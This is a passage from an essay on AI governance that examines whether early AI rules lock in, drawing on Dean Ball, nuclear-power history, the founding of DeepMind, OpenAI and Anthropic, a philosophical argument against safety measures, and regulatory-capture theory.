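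Future measurements could show whether a lead becomes worth more if AI progress speeds up, by tracking both the lag in months and the gap in capability. If copying gets faster along with research, the lag will shrink and the gap on Epoch's index will stay near 8 points, as people who dismiss the first-mover premise would expect. If the lag stays at several months while the gap widens, a lead will be worth more than it used to be. The comparison would have to include the models that companies use internally, since a self-reinforcing speedup would show up there first.

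The latest public figures don't yet settle the question. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Tom's Hardware reports scores of 47 and 65 for the same models on another of the company's indexes, which looks like a much wider gap. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests behind that second index, and Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones, so those scores alone don't show how much of the gap is new.

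## Are early AI rules hard to undo?

Many people who doubt that the first advanced AI will permanently set the course of the future think that the first AI laws might. The evidence so far is mixed. Politicians have already cancelled one major early measure and postponed part of another, but both were easy to change because few people had come to depend on them. American nuclear power, the usual precedent, is a better example of rules continuing to grow than of rules being impossible to remove.

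### How a rule gains defenders

The argument resembles David's account of the typewriter keyboard, because each person who adapts to a rule gives others a reason to keep it. It goes roughly like this:

1. A legislature passes a rule while a danger is on everyone's mind, and gives an agency the job of enforcing it. The agency's staff now have an interest in the rule, and so do the lawyers, auditors and compliance officers whom companies hire.
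2. Companies design their products and procedures around the rule. Once they have paid for this, repeal can't give them the money back.
3. If an official repeals a rule and an accident follows, everyone knows whom to blame. Hardly anyone blames an official for leaving a needless rule alone.
4. Nobody sees the products that the rule prevented, so the people who would have used them don't campaign for repeal.

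Two invented examples show how strong these effects can be. Suppose a company must spend $20 million to prepare for a rule and then $1 million a year for ten years to comply. Blocking the rule before it passes would save the company $30 million. Once the company has prepared, repeal would save it only $10 million. Now suppose that repeal would save 100 lives a year by speeding up new products, but would bring a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. On average, repeal would save a net 90 lives a year. But the 100 people saved would never know that repeal had saved them, while an accident would lead to hearings and resignations.

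Repeal is still possible. A company that pays heavily every year will keep lobbying for it, and a new government may want to undo its predecessor's work. The mechanism is strongest when most of the cost comes at the start, or when it falls on people who don't know they are paying.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he argued for waiting because "regulation invites path dependency." He fears that ambitious early laws would lock society into a "suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the world their supporters want to avoid. His case doesn't depend on AI being an ordinary technology, since he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80% or more.

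Ball's main example is open-weight models. He worries that an AI company might one day be worth $50 trillion and have far too much power over everyone else. Open models could prevent this by spreading the ability to build AI, but a law written today with other dangers in mind might cripple them. He accepts that open models might turn out to be terrible, and thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to decide.

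Another example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills while working. If engineers achieve it by giving models a much larger working memory, Ball expects the rules to need little change. If models instead rewrite their own parameters, the risks will be quite different, since a model that passed its tests in March might behave differently by June. He doesn't want a law that assumes either outcome.

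The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits for certainty may act too late. He thought early rules could also give officials practice, and that officials could revise the rules each year, as software companies improve a product after release. Ball answered that democratic governments are meant to react to what people want. He makes exceptions for well-defined problems. Quantum computers, for instance, are almost certain to break today's encryption, so he thinks governments are right to prepare replacements now.

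Ball has followed his own advice. He opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supported its milder successor, SB 53, a year later. OpenAI's o1 came out in between and convinced him that serious risks were closer than he had thought. He points out that no catastrophe happened in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented, but a single year without one is weak evidence about whether a precaution against rare disasters is needed.

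Ball also expects other interest groups to take over any agency created to deal with catastrophic risks. He thinks teachers, actors and therapists will want to use the agency's powers to protect their jobs as AI threatens them. He cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that reserve mental-health services for humans. He admits that some such protections may be good for society, and that there has been less of this behaviour than he expected two years earlier.

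*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative to a single regulator. Government would authorize and oversee several competing private bodies. An AI company could volunteer to have one of them check whether it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the company would gain protection from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over what its customers did with its models. The private bodies would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time, because models change almost weekly. In the interview, Ball suggested borrowing from bank supervision, in which officials can tell a bank that a practice is legal but could get out of hand, then check on it six months later.

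This design would make some mistakes easier to correct. If one private body used a foolish test, companies could move to another, and the government could compare the results. But companies could also move to whichever body was most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings were far too generous. Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and the proposal depends heavily on whether they work.

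Ball's argument also applies to his own lawsuit protection, which could be hard to undo. He mentions Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, when the web was tiny, and huge companies then grew up around it. It is still in force even though both Donald Trump and Joe Biden have called for its repeal. Protection from liability can gain defenders just as a safety requirement can, so AI companies might defend Ball's version long after it had stopped making sense.

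### Would society regulate AI anyway?

Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who doubts that any group's values will rule forever, also argues against pushing for rules early because he expects society's default response to AI to be strong already. In April 2024 he wrote in his 2020 thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, that he thinks people have regulated most technologies too heavily, and he found it hard to name one that is clearly underregulated. If AI follows the same pattern, safety advocates who push for more rules will move regulation further past the right level.

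Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with the counterexample of synthetic biology, including experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also thought AI itself was badly underregulated, even leaving aside the problem of alignment. He gave a 3% chance that someone would build an AI that year that could make AI research ten times as fast, and thought the damage if a foreign power stole it was reason enough to require very tight security.

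Barnett's argument holds only if the default response is too strong and people are slow to correct it. If legislators soon repealed excessive rules, they would do little lasting harm. His prediction hasn't held up well at the US federal level, where the main AI measure of 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. It better fits the state laws on therapy chatbots, but those came from worries about jobs and patients that had little to do with AI safety advocates.

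### What stopped American nuclear power?

Many critics of AI rules see nuclear power as the clearest case of regulators strangling a good technology. In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute argues that progressive supporters of nuclear power don't want to call for deregulation, so they deny that regulation raised its costs.

By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, collected the reasons, often more than one for a single reactor.

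| Reason for cancellation | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About 50 |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing regulations, licensing delays and uncertainty about future standards | 37 |
| Other sources of electricity had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Trouble raising money was the only reason for five of these cancellations. Utilities never blamed changing regulations alone, although regulators would have been a convenient excuse. But the reasons overlap, which hides some of regulation's effect. The Energy Information Administration notes that new rules made plants slower and more expensive to build, which made them harder to finance and helped coal compete.

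The slump also began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which regulation tightened sharply. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They were short of money and expected people to need less energy. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities also cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, covered power plants of all kinds in *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980). It listed slow, uncoordinated regulation and slowing growth in demand among five main causes of the cancellations and delays.

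Regulation had more to do with the rise in costs. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American reactors finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. He blames the variety of designs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which changed its requirements while plants were under construction. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) also lists these changes among the causes of the industry's falling productivity.

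Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to measure how much each cause contributed to cost overruns. They split the cost of one standard plant into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase. A 1988 government database lists many reasons for the rise in indirect costs, including new safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, work that crews had to redo, and low morale.

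Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its direct costs more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 30% of that rise came from safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. This figure covers only the containment building, which accounts for 3–4% of a plant's cost, and it leaves out some of the delay from stricter quality rules, which the study counted under research and development. People sometimes quote it as regulation's share of nuclear costs, but that share could be well above 30% or below it. Poor management clearly mattered too. In a survey of workers at six plants, a lack of materials and tools accounted for 27% of their unproductive time.

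In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many places than in the United States, and sometimes fell. That suggests something about America made nuclear power expensive, though it doesn't show that the cause was regulation. The comparison may also make the other countries look better than they should. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object that the study cherry-picks data and leaves out interest payments, which are largest when a plant takes a long time to build.

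Regulation probably did a lot of damage to nuclear power, but weak demand and high interest rates would have stopped many reactors anyway. The history also supports the lock-in argument less well than critics suppose, because builders suffered when the rules kept changing, usually becoming stricter, after construction had begun. Revising AI rules every year, as Wiblin suggests, could cause similar problems, though changes should cost less when a product takes months to develop instead of a decade.

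California has a better example of lock-in. In 1976 the state banned new nuclear plants until certain problems, including waste disposal, were solved. The law in effect had an end date, but it depended on an event the state couldn't bring about by itself. The federal government still has no permanent disposal site, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Wisconsin repealed a similar law in 2016, after 33 years.

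### What has happened to AI rules so far?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The European Union (EU) has also retreated, but less far. Its AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. That July, days before the deadline, an amending law called the Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same law added bans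 on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

These cases refute the claim that early AI rules can't be undone, but they are a weak test of the lock-in mechanism. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and this one didn't last long enough to create a large profession that depended on it. The EU's high-risk duties hadn't yet taken effect, and they remain law, so anyone who wants to stop them permanently will have to win another vote. The licensing schemes proposed in 2023 never became law in the United States. A fair test would need an AI statute that companies had obeyed for five or ten years, and hardly any exist.

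Parts of Biden's order have also outlasted it. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out some of the order's tasks. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. CAISI now tests models such as GLM-5.2. This fits the first step of the mechanism, in which an agency comes to exist independently of the rule it was set up to carry out, though CAISI adapted to the new administration instead of defending the old rule.

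The threshold of 10^26 operations spread too, first to SB 1047 and then to SB 53, despite Ball's efforts to have it removed. Ball argues that a fixed threshold captures more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and that such thresholds missed some new reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. The number is AI law's closest parallel to the QWERTY keyboard, since legislators keep using it partly because earlier legislators did. But it would be fairly easy to change, so its persistence may only be habit.

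### Acting early or acting late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to know which changes it needs. By the time they do, businesses and daily life depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Ball stresses how little people know early on, while safety advocates stress how hard change becomes later. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which can apply to laws as well as technologies.

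A February 2024 exchange in Barnett's thread shows how hard this advice is to apply. One reader argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so people should take time to learn more before building the most powerful systems. Barnett asked whether it would have been good to delay the Industrial Revolution for the same reason. Another reader thought it might have been, if people at the time could have used the delay to learn something useful. Delay keeps options open only if people use the time well, and those who die during the delay lose the chance to benefit from the technology.

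In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues for "building the brakes", which means preparing ways to slow AI development that governments can use if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This partly answers Ball, because a government can prepare these measures without using them. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within one country, but thinks it has better prospects than international limits. Companies could keep competing while a neutral official certifies that the next step in development is safe, much as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any.

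This arrangement would be harder to run between rival countries. An international inspector might need to see an American system's most valuable secrets to certify it, and the United States would assume that China would get them too. Governments might avoid the problem by merging their projects into one, or by letting one country with overwhelming military power enforce the limits. Both would concentrate power dangerously, which Carlsmith counts among his central concerns about restraint.

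Progress in software makes the problem worse. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A limit on computing power would also have to shrink to keep working. After four years (six halvings), inspectors would have to look for projects only a 64th as large to prevent the same capability. A law that began with a handful of giant data centres would then have to cover far more of the economy. Critics who expect emergency powers to grow are right to worry about this, even if every official is honest.

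Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies, requiring openness about what they do, and adding sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses reverse one part of the mechanism, because doing nothing ends the rule instead of preserving it, but they don't remove the fear of blame. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then kept renewing some of them until 2020. But it let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire on schedule in 2004. A sunset clause seems to work when a rule has strong opponents, and may do little when voters are frightened and the rule's drawbacks are hard to see.

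Transparency duties, which Toner also favours, are easier to defend early. They burden companies less than a ban would, and they produce the knowledge that Collingridge thought people lacked at the start. If the danger turns out to be small, companies will have written some unnecessary reports. California's nuclear ban also suggests that ending a restriction should not depend on proof that may never come. Carlsmith similarly warns safety advocates against requiring a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts before lifting a pause, because waiting has its own dangers.

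### Can rules lock in if technology does not?

A critic can believe without contradiction that laws are harder to change than technology. An AI company that falls behind may lose its customers within months, and leads have been short in recent years, which suggests that rivals usually catch up. A country has only one legislature at a time, so a citizen who dislikes its AI law can't switch to a different one without moving abroad.

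But much of what keeps a bad rule in place can also keep a bad technology in place. If hospitals, banks and armies build their work around certain AI systems, they too will have staff who know those systems, money they can't recover and little idea of what they gave up. A lack of rules can become just as entrenched, as Section 230 shows. Ball is consistent, since he fears both an overpowerful regulator and a $50 trillion company. A critic who sees lock-in in new laws but not in new technologies needs to explain why they differ.

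A company that is only briefly ahead can still do something irreversible, so short leads don't settle the question either. Trump could cancel Biden's AI order with one signature, but no government can take back a dangerous open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

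## Did warnings about AI help start the race they warned of?

Some critics accuse safety advocates of starting the race they now want to stop. In the Palladium magazine essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that advocates spent two decades telling people that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and that some software entrepreneurs believed them and set out to build it. Landau-Taylor thinks advocates are now repeating the mistake with governments.

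Landau-Taylor also thinks they should have foreseen it. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalists, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, why their campaign would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. One of them then ran Yudkowsky's institute. By Landau-Taylor's account, both knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would be larger. The account rests on his memory alone, and he admits that his own forecast was partly wrong, since he had imagined a race against foreign states, not between American companies. But it is relevant to Liebowitz and Margolis's test, which is whether people could have known of a better option at the time.

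### What the founders wrote

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Scott Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes Legg as a very early proponent of AI safety who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. It also quotes Hassabis on the idea of pausing close to superintelligence so that the world's best mathematicians could analyse the system. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met one of the founders at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky originally wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner. Some of his early influence may therefore have come from excitement about AI rather than warnings.

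The record for OpenAI is better, because the founders' emails came out when Musk sued the company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that in November he proposed bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. In an interview that a commenter quotes under *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Musk said that OpenAI exists because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wasn't taking safety seriously enough.

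By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control the company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but told him his own terms could make him a dictator.

These emails support a narrower charge than Landau-Taylor's. OpenAI's founders acted not only because they feared AI but also because they believed that nobody could stop it and that whoever got there first would have enormous power, which is the first-mover premise again. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, Kokotajlo says that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and use the lead to make it safe, but that the plan collapsed when OpenAI's founders, who didn't trust him with that much power, started a rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more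 enmity usually make disaster more likely, and OpenAI's founders added a team out of enmity.

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, as Smoking Robot (2023) reported. The tweet was partly a jibe at Yudkowsky, who had been attacking the industry, so it is weak evidence that he did more than anyone else.

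Money from the movement is easier to trace. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised a little under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, so the grant was perhaps a fifth of the total. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. Alexander writes that most of the $580 million Anthropic then raised came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed this. Of the three companies, Anthropic is the hardest to imagine without the safety movement.

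### Would someone else have built it?

Google and Facebook were spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed. In 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside their budgets. Two years later Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. He also expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, and thought that with enough of it somebody would find the right algorithms. Google had published the transformer a month before he made these estimates, without OpenAI's help.

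But people don't always build a technology as soon as they have the ingredients. Google had the chips and the transformer, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT first and Google hurried out its own chatbot a few months later. Grace (2022) thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, and gives penicillin as an example in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

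Falling costs put a rough limit on how long the delay could have been. According to Carlsmith, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the price of computing power also halves every two years, the cost of matching a given model halves every six months. A company willing to spend a tenth as much as OpenAI would then reach the same point about 20 months later, and one willing to spend a hundredth about 40 months later. The delay might have been longer, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did some of the research that made training cheaper.

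The safety movement probably sped up the arrival of today's AI by a few years at most. It may have had a larger effect on who leads the field. Without the founders who worried about AI risk, the leading companies might have been Google without DeepMind, and Facebook, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Whether that world would be safer depends on how much the founders' concern has changed what their companies do.

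### Why the movement worked with the laboratories

Alexander opened his essay by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety was like this, and he defended the arrangement. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those capable of shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead would pass to companies that cared less. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

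He made those dates up, and admitted that a gap of thirty years might change the answer by giving alignment researchers time for a breakthrough. He had other reasons. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to slow down near the end, or help write regulations.

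The safety teams are the best part of this defence, but their work has also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Legg, published a method for training AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They meant it as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT, which did more than any warning to speed up the race. The hope of influence has fared worse, since OpenAI's board used its power over the company to remove Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days.

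Grace's essay is the best-known criticism from inside the movement. She had noticed that people around her were willing to spend a decade trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She replies that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, which the American regulator kept out of human trials for about thirty years. She is also "particularly skeptical" that having caring people inside the companies helps much. She argues that if a superintelligent system will pursue its own goals whatever its makers want, the feelings of the person who switches it on hardly matter, though she would still give a lot to be in the room when it is switched on.

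She also built a model to test the reasoning behind OpenAI. In it, a careful team faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed. AI developed without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also a little more foolish and spoils 5% of its successes. If the careful team races, it wins half the time. If it works only on safety, it never wins, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work.

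In a simplified version of her calculation that counts mediocre futures as worthless, racing is worth 84% of the best possible future (0.86 × 0.975) and pure safety work is worth 88% (0.93 × 0.95). Helping a worse rival to be careful is therefore better than trying to win, unless less than about 16% of the benefit reaches the rival. For OpenAI's founders, the better choice depended on whether DeepMind and Google would have used safety research from outsiders. Their emails suggest that they didn't trust Hassabis enough to test this.

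### Will governments repeat the pattern?

Landau-Taylor predicts that once the American government believes AI is too important to leave to companies, it will fund military research, as he says it has done with every powerful technology for a century. He expects the same researchers to then move to military laboratories and keep talking about safety. Some evidence supports him. In 2017 Brockman outlined three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit, then a for-profit company, then an undated "Government project". In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

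But his history is too simple. The United States developed biological weapons for about 25 years, but President Nixon gave them up in 1969. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act were also attempts to regulate AI, however weak they turned out to be. And politicians who want a race usually talk about China, which would have been a rival even without Yudkowsky's writing.

Landau-Taylor also says advocates of delay can't explain how going slower would lead to better decisions, apart from Yudkowsky's hope of waiting for more intelligent humans. Grace had named several mechanisms two years earlier: safety research continues each year, public opinion can change quickly, and relations between countries change. Landau-Taylor makes a stronger point when he says that a delay could push AGI into a period of worse government as easily as a better one. But he then says that if AGI were coming soon, he would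 want it sooner, before American institutions decay further. That preference relies on a forecast about institutions that is as hard to justify as the AI forecasts he rejects.

### The doomed rock climber

Landau-Taylor's complaint is about what advocates said. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, make a philosophical argument that safety measures themselves could be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind onlooker should refuse. For AI, the argument has four premises:

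1. **Certain Failure:** A safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
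4. **Common Decency:** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend the argument to all precautions, since sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to choose which premise to reject.

Optimists reject Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Second, near-perfect safety takes precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. Third, if AI's power to protect only matches its power to harm, it will sometimes fail to prevent harm.

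People who favour mitigation accept that a failure will come but want to limit the damage, so they reject Getting Worse. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same obstacles, though they concede that some measures are like handles fixed to the cliff, which would help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she falls.

A third group, whom the paper calls holists, looks beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but you should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues say that holists reject the Comparison premise, but the premise holds in their example, because the first attack does get larger. Getting Worse fails instead, since a worse first disaster doesn't mean a worse world. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the holists that AI is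 less predictable than this terrorist. A small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and apparent safety might attract money that brings the final catastrophe closer.

The conclusion depends on Certain Failure, which implies that every safety measure only delays failure. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people and the toll doubles each year. A measure that postpones the failure by a year raises the toll to 20,000. But if it also has a better than 50% chance of preventing the failure for good, it lowers the expected toll. For a three-year delay, the chance would have to be above 87.5%. The argument therefore needs lasting success to be unlikely, though not impossible, and the three obstacles show only that it would be difficult. One reader asked whether the paper simply assumes its conclusion.

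The argument also weakens once a failure would kill everyone, because postponing that failure adds no deaths and gives people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues notice this and reply that an AI could do worse than kill us, for instance by torturing people forever.

Another reader objected that the main measure many safety advocates want is a halt. A halt keeps the climber where she is, unlike chalk, so the Comparison premise doesn't apply to it. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument. Yudkowsky could accept all four premises and keep campaigning for a halt. Alexander, who defended safety teams inside the companies, would have to show that their work does more than help AI advance.

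## Do AI safety rules protect the largest companies?

Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a powerful model would probably protect the largest companies, and heavy liability for releasing open-weight models could too. But the main state laws in California and New York put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and several of the biggest developers opposed an earlier California bill.

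A rule can protect incumbents, the companies that already lead a market, even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere. Its effects depend on who must pay, how much, and whether new companies can still enter the market.

### Why a company might want regulation

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Governments can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought most industries with political influence would prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

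Stigler's study of trucking is closer to the AI dispute, because it concerns limits that served a respectable public purpose, protecting the roads, and also protected the railways. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, he found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better.

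People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder claim, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large drug companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Peltzman also blames the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 for the exit of many small banks, although the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s.

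Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives sometimes worried that he would get rid of costly rules. He explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that very different groups can want the same law. Baptists campaign to close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain when the bars are closed.

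In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen warned that big companies would profit from rules that created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he compared AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere believers wanted to ban alcohol and organized criminals stood to get rich from the ban. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted both large companies and start-ups to build aggressively without government interference.

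Yandle's theory doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong, since alcohol does the same damage whoever sells it. To apply the theory to an AI bill, a critic has to show that the bill would keep out competitors and that the companies it would protect want it.

Even a rule that drives nobody out of business can help a market leader. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit from making its rivals more expensive to run, because it is better to compete against high-cost firms than low-cost ones. Suppose a leader and its rivals all charge $20 a month, and a new rule adds $1 to the leader's monthly cost per customer and $3 to each rival's. If the rivals raise their price to $23, the leader can do the same and earn $2 more from each customer it keeps. But writing a safety plan or testing a model costs about the same however many customers a company has,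 so these costs mostly affect who can afford to enter the market.

### A $5 million rule

Suppose an AI safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year for staff, testing and an outside audit. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million, which could be its entire profit. If the rule applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing. But a company with exactly $500 million pays 1% of its revenue, still a hundred times the percentage the largest company pays.

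The $500 million line can also leave a company that crosses it with less profit than if it had stayed just below. If companies keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, one just below the line earns about $50 million. Once it crosses, it needs another $50 million in sales to make up for the $5 million it now spends on the rule. A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow that much in about seven weeks, but one that grows slowly might have a reason to stay below the line.

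These disadvantages are real but small compared with the cost of building a leading model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, and mentions a supercomputer for OpenAI's models that reportedly cost Microsoft $1.2 billion. The hypothetical $5 million is less than 5% of the training cost and about 0.4% of the supercomputer's cost.

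Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a lot, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. A newcomer also needs scarce chips, has to hire experts away from the leaders, and lacks the private data that large technology companies have collected. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its investment in the company. These barriers are lower for less capable models, where Vipra and Korinek expect fierce competition.

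None of this requires a safety rule. Their forecast has held up only in part, because followers have kept catching up within months and no single company has taken over. But they allowed for a small group of leaders as well as a monopoly, and only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

Vipra and Korinek share the critics' concern about regulation. Most compliance costs are fixed, so they are a smaller burden for large firms. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has cited the EU's data-protection law as a template for AI rules, and some analysts suspect he did so because the law was harder on smaller companies. Vipra and Korinek also expect a concentrated industry to lobby harder, since each company has more to gain.

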